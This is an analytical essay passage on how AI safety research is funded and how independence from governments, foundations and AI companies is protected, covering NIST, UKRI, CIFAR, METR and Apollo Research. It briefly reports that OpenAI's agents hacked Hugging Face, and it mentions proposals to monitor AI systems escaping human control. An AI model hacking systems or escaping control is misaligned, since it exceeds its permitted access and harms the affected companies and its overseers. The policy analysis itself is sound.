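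*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reports that, according to a committee spokeswoman, NIST told staff on 2 November that it intended to fund AI safety research at two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. The agency did not mention the plan at a public meeting later that month or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December. Lawmakers also objected to the quality of research by some outside groups, which they said often "hide behind secrecy". They cited a report on biological weapons by RAND, a large American think tank, as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

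The letter did not name the groups that NIST planned to fund. Two unnamed people told the reporter that RAND was one of them, but the committee would not confirm this. One of the two people worked on policy at a large technology company, which might have had its own reasons to criticise a group focused on AI risks. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

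RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Senior RAND staff had contributed extensively to the executive order that led to the new institute. If NIST planned to fund RAND, an organisation with foundation money would have helped design a government programme and then received money from it. Mila's leaders were in a similar position when they sat on the committee that advised Québec on AI funding. The critics quoted in the report thought RAND and its donor gave too much weight to catastrophic risks for which there was little evidence. RAND's expertise could also explain why the White House consulted it.

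Lawmakers from both parties criticized NIST for planning two grants without a competition, and this complaint is stronger than the one about RAND's views. NIST spends taxpayers' money, and an open call would have let other groups apply and let outsiders see the criteria. Coefficient Giving does not have to hold an open call, so it could give Resolution $160 million after six weeks of private talks. Congress can check an agency's choices in a way that nobody can check a foundation's.

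Political scrutiny can improve research, but it can also discourage it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed an AI safety bill in California, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of the dangers it addressed. Casper and colleagues cite her argument as an example of demanding too much proof before acting. If Congress refuses to fund research on a danger until someone demonstrates it, foundations may be the only ones left to fund the search for evidence.

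### When the donor's wealth comes from AI

Much of the future foundation money will probably come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. Resolution expects that Anthropic's stock market listing and the OpenAI Foundation could bring in very large sums for safety research.

Critics argue that depending on this wealth will make it harder for organisations to criticise the companies that produced it. Donors would not need to make threats because, as in industrial selection, they would fund groups whose work already fits their own view of AI. Many donors would have formed that view while working at one of those companies. A group that tests the company's models might therefore grow faster than one that wants a court to stop their release.

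The value of donated shares also depends on the company's success. Suppose a safety group gets half its income from donors who each give away a tenth of their shares every year. If its report on a dangerous model cuts the share price by a fifth, the group loses 10% of its income. No donor has punished the group, but its director can predict the loss before publishing. Abdalla and Abdalla made a simpler version of this point about the Vector Institute in Toronto, which got about a third of its money from industry. They thought it unreasonable to assume that the risk of losing that money had no effect on what the institute did in public, though they accepted that its silence on ethical issues might have other causes.

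There are good objections to this argument. Anthropic's staff have varied opinions, and some may fund the company's critics. Donors who are worried about AI may want harsh findings, and a group that never published any would soon stop being useful to them. Some private donors already fund work that AI companies would dislike. According to Manifund, the priorities of Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, include speed limits on AI, stricter liability laws and off-switches.

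Coefficient Giving's grantees also criticise AI companies. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped carry out an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not put Redwood's largest grant at risk, because its money did not come from OpenAI. If the OpenAI Foundation became its main funder, Redwood would find it much harder to take part in another such investigation. Coefficient's own money is less of a problem here, although about four-fifths of the more than $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025 came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz's old company, Facebook, belongs to Meta, which develops AI models. Other donors supplied the remaining $200 million or more.

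Supporters of foundation money argue that the field would barely exist without it. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when few other donors took the subject seriously. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first class and now trains about 100 at a time. The foundation also helped NSF start an AI safety programme when few governments had one.

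This history explains why so much of the money comes from one place, and it is a strong reason not to blame foundations for filling a gap that governments left. It does not settle whether a group can criticise the company behind its donors' wealth, because the early money did not come from today's leading AI companies. A private funder's choices can also affect who works for governments. MATS reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety, and Coefficient says these fellows make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some government institutes. Some of the people who now choose research questions for governments therefore entered the field through a foundation-funded programme.

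## Rules meant to protect independence

The people who advise governments on AI safety, award the grants and do the research often know one another, and some do all three. Independence therefore depends partly on rules that limit what each person can decide. No single rule covers all the ways a funder can shape research, and there is little evidence on how well most of the rules work.

### Peer review and the Haldane principle

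When outside experts choose the projects, a minister cannot reject a proposal because its findings might be awkward. The minister still decides what the call covers, who may apply and whether the programme continues. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that company money may give researchers an advantage when they later compete for government grants, so peer review can also reinforce an earlier funder's choices. Evidence that peer review protects findings is limited, because McCrabb and colleagues' study of health trials was too small to settle the question.

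Britain's version of this safeguard is the Haldane principle, named after Richard Haldane, a politician who chaired a committee on the organisation of government in 1918. Haldane's report praised an arrangement in which a minister answered to Parliament for research money while a council of scientists vouched for the quality of the proposals, but it contained no general principle of scientific freedom. Edgerton's *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy* traces the idea to the early 1960s, when the Conservative politician Lord Hailsham used it to attack Labour's plans for a technology ministry.

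The principle became law in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which set up UKRI, the national funding body. The government's original bill did not mention it, but ministers added it by amendment in February 2017, which the British Academy (2017) welcomed. Section 103 defines it as the principle that "decisions on individual research proposals are best taken following an evaluation" of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. The minister must "have regard to" the principle when giving UKRI money, setting conditions or issuing directions, which legally means considering it but not necessarily following it.

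Under section 102 the minister can also give UKRI binding directions on how to allocate and spend its grants. These sections require the minister to publish the size of each grant, but not the directions. The Act bars ministers from tying university funding from Research England, a part of UKRI, to particular research programmes. This ban does not cover the research councils, which pay for most individual projects.

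In *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones distinguishes between steering research and directing it. Jones sat on the governing council of one of the research councils. The government steered when it gave the councils extra money for quantum technology and let them choose the research groups. It directed when it decided that a new centre for graphene, an ultra-thin form of carbon, should be in Manchester. Jones worries most about a government that orders funders to abandon a whole subject. The 2017 definition offers little protection against that, because a minister can do it without judging individual proposals.

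Liz Kendall, then science secretary, relied on a similar reading in November 2025. She reserved £8 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion budget over five years for national priorities and denied that this breached the principle, according to Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025). She was probably right on the Act's wording, since reviewers can still choose the projects within each priority. But Jones called the new system "much more hands-on, state-led" in Times Higher Education's *Will UKRI’s funding buckets shore up UK research’s sandcastle?*.

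### Research inside a department

The Act's version of the principle covers only money that goes through UKRI, so it does not apply to the UK AI Security Institute's own research. Haldane would not have expected it to. LSE's *Lessons from the past* (2019) explains that he wanted research councils alongside departmental research, with each doing different work under a different kind of control. A department needs answers to its own questions, and a minister who could not choose those questions would have little reason to fund a laboratory.

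As a state laboratory, the institute is exposed to government reorganisation. In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT, the institute's parent department. Responsibility for AI policy and for dealing with the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The change may give the institute's warnings a more powerful audience, but it also brings the institute's agenda closer to the prime minister's.

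Public money that goes through UKRI can also be exposed to political pressure. The Alan Turing Institute's core grant came from a research council, but the principle did not stop a minister from pressing the institute to turn to defence. This is because the principle's legal definition covers individual proposals, not an institute's overall mission.

### Canada's separate bodies

Canada relies more on keeping funders separate from ministries than on a legal definition like Britain's. Its three federal granting councils judge proposals by peer review. Ministers still set the councils' budgets and can create programmes with economic aims, such as the fund behind IVADO's grant.

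CIFAR is a charity, which puts it one step further from government. Its long agreements with ISED make it hard for a minister to stop a project midway, but offer little protection when they come up for renewal.

CIFAR also has a statement on institutional neutrality, which normally means that an organisation takes no official side in political disputes and leaves its members free to do so. This can help a professor who criticises federal AI policy, because there is no official CIFAR position to contradict. But neutrality cannot make ISED renew the funding, and a strictly neutral organisation may feel unable to object when a government stops funding a subject.

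### Publication and disclosure

McCrabb and colleagues found that the interference health researchers reported most often was a funder's reluctance to publish unwelcome results. The most direct response is a right to publish without the funder's approval, though the study did not test whether this solves the problem. A good clause might give the funder 30 days to comment but no veto. It would not help if the funder controlled the data or if the researchers softened their conclusions to win the next grant.

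Some journals offer a stronger guarantee through registered reports, in which reviewers approve a study's design and the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company could look at its own data first and propose only studies likely to turn out well. Publishing a plan in advance offers even less protection. One paper from Meta's joint study of the 2020 US election listed about three dozen departures from its plan. The study's independent observer described the arrangement as "independence by permission" because Meta had to approve the experiments.

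Disclosure lets readers take a funder's interests into account, though it does not block any route of influence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, names its clients and describes the work it did for them. The clients named in *Support us* include xAI, Anthropic and DSIT. For government money, the amount is often public but the detailed conditions are not, so a disclosure that named only the ministry would leave out the conditions, which are the most useful part.

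Disclosure often fails in practice. Some authors leave out their company ties, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that some academics with substantial funding from a company had edited or reviewed research relevant to it. They propose that journals ask authors and reviewers about their interests several times, share a database of the answers and retract papers whose authors fail to disclose.

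### Advisers with something to gain

Rules on conflicts of interest stop people from judging proposals that could benefit them. They usually take effect only once proposals arrive, so an adviser may already have helped choose the subject, as Yoshua Bengio may have done at the Alignment Project before LawZero applied.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the foundation's staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. Co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, found no evidence that this had influenced the foundation's grants.

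A ban on such ties would exclude much of a small field. Funders could instead publish who recused themselves from each decision, which would take little effort and let outsiders check whether the rules worked. Nobody has compared AI safety grants made with and without these rules, so the case for them rests on argument.

### More funders, for longer

Having several funders protects researchers against losing a grant and against a funder that refuses to pay for a subject. This safeguard is among the best supported by evidence, because the American stem cell researchers who coped best with the 2001 restrictions had rich universities or foreign partners. The protection is weaker when the funders want the same thing, as the Canadian and Québec governments do at Mila. AI researchers in Britain will also have fewer separate programmes to choose from, because UKRI will replace its councils' AI programmes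 with a single one, according to Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come*.

Redwood Research depends on a few large grants, and such income can be uneven. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop may look worse than it was, because American charities often record a multi-year grant in full in the year the funder promises it. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and could cover that from savings.

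Long grants delay the pressure to please a funder. The study of US federal funding cuts offers indirect evidence that this matters, since researchers with a recent award were largely unaffected. An endowment, a sum invested to provide a permanent income, would remove the pressure almost entirely, but it is expensive. At an illustrative return of 4%, the C$300 million offered to LawZero would provide C$12 million a year, or C$60,000 for each of the 200 staff it hopes to employ, with nothing left for computing.

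### What it costs to refuse money

METR is a non-profit that tests whether developers of the most advanced AI agents risk losing control of them. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its money comes from foundations, individuals, the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. However, it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

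The rule on employees used to be looser. Barnes, METR's head, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an appeal for donations, that METR would take money from company staff other than senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule could become costly, since much of the new money for AI safety will probably come from people who own shares in AI companies. Barnes also wrote that METR competes with those companies for staff and that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree. METR has still grown, and in its *Progress Report* (2026) it thanked donors for helping it hire researchers from leading doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer.

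If a research group refuses a company's money, the company can't threaten to withdraw it, but can still withdraw access to its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But they could redact their own confidential information, and any of them could leave the project without the public knowing.

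METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement in smaller ways. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises is a reason to trust those conclusions. But readers cannot tell how the report would have differed if the companies had been required to take part.

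Apollo Research, another evaluator, by contrast generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), payment cannot depend on the result, Apollo takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a client do not work on that client's evaluation. These rules prevent Apollo from being rewarded for a favourable result, but it may still hope for another contract.

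Cochrane found that sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor's product, which is a good reason to prefer METR's approach of refusing company money. Nobody has yet compared paid and unpaid evaluators testing the same AI model, so the case for this approach still depends on the analogy with drug trials.

### The published rules compared

The table covers grant programmes, the large award to LawZero and the two evaluators.

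| Programme or body | Who chooses the work | Publication | Conflicts and outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's safety grants | CIFAR; its announcements do not name reviewers or give scoring criteria | New knowledge is an expected result of CIFAR's federal agreement | Statement on institutional neutrality |
| IVADO's 2026 clusters | Outside experts score; IVADO's leaders decide | Open access required; IVADO need not see papers first | Everyone eligible for funding declares conflicts |
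| Canada and Germany's offer to LawZero | Ministers, by negotiation | Terms not public | No minister or official among the board members named in January 2026 |
| UK Systemic AI Safety Grants | Outside assessors and a panel; the institute decides | Grantees must make every reasonable effort to share findings | First-round assessors came from outside the institute |
| Alignment Project | The institute's experts screen outlines; a separate panel and board decide | Each funder sets any limits | Checks from the first review; Bengio's part in LawZero's award not public |
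| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF and its peer reviewers | US federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish | Foundation staff could not join a proposal |
| AI Forge | A governing council | Work must be of a kind that researchers normally publish | Companies help to run the programme |
| METR's 2026 risk report | METR, with companies that agree to take part | Companies may redact but not veto | No company money; free model access |
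| Apollo Research | Apollo and its clients | Apollo redacts sensitive information | Pay never depends on results; staff with a stake step aside |

LawZero's C$300 million award is the largest, at more than six times the Alignment Project's £27 million, but its terms are the least public. Outsiders can learn much more about the conditions of a £200,000 British grant. Publishing the LawZero contract, with any sensitive technical details removed, would show whether either government can delay a paper or claim the results.

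### Paying evaluators without letting companies choose them

In 2025 and 2026 several groups argued for more independent ways to fund work on AI's risks. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues call for an international body to watch for AI systems escaping human control. They think steady funding from outside the industry would be the most valuable structural change, and that philanthropy could pay for a start now. Monitors would also depend less on companies for access, since they could use public evidence such as conversations that users post online. But Bollinger and colleagues accept that much of the most revealing evidence, such as companies' internal logs, is private. Their case rests on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and nobody has tried the full design.

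A pooled fund would combine money from many donors and let an independent panel spend it, so that no evaluator would depend on one company for its income. The AI Safety Fund came close to this but stayed small, and donors can leave a voluntary fund. Pooling also gives little protection if each donor keeps a say in how the money is spent, as the Alignment Project's rules allow.

A levy would require each large developer to pay a public body, which would appoint the evaluators and set their pay. The levy need not be large. A charge of 0.1% on the $12 billion or more that Anthropic spent on operations last year would raise at least $12 million, more than the annual budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer could no longer drop an evaluator after a harsh report, but the government would gain that power, so the body would need protection from ministers as well as from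 companies. Its income would also rise and fall with the industry's, so it might be reluctant to recommend anything that would slow the industry down.

A fund or levy would not give evaluators access to unreleased models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want governments to pay for independent research on technology and require companies to share data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act has begun to do for online platforms. Independent boards would decide who gets access, so a company could not choose only friendly researchers. METR staff have helped write AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A standard could make it easier to see when a company offers poor terms, but only a law or a binding contract could stop the company from withdrawing.
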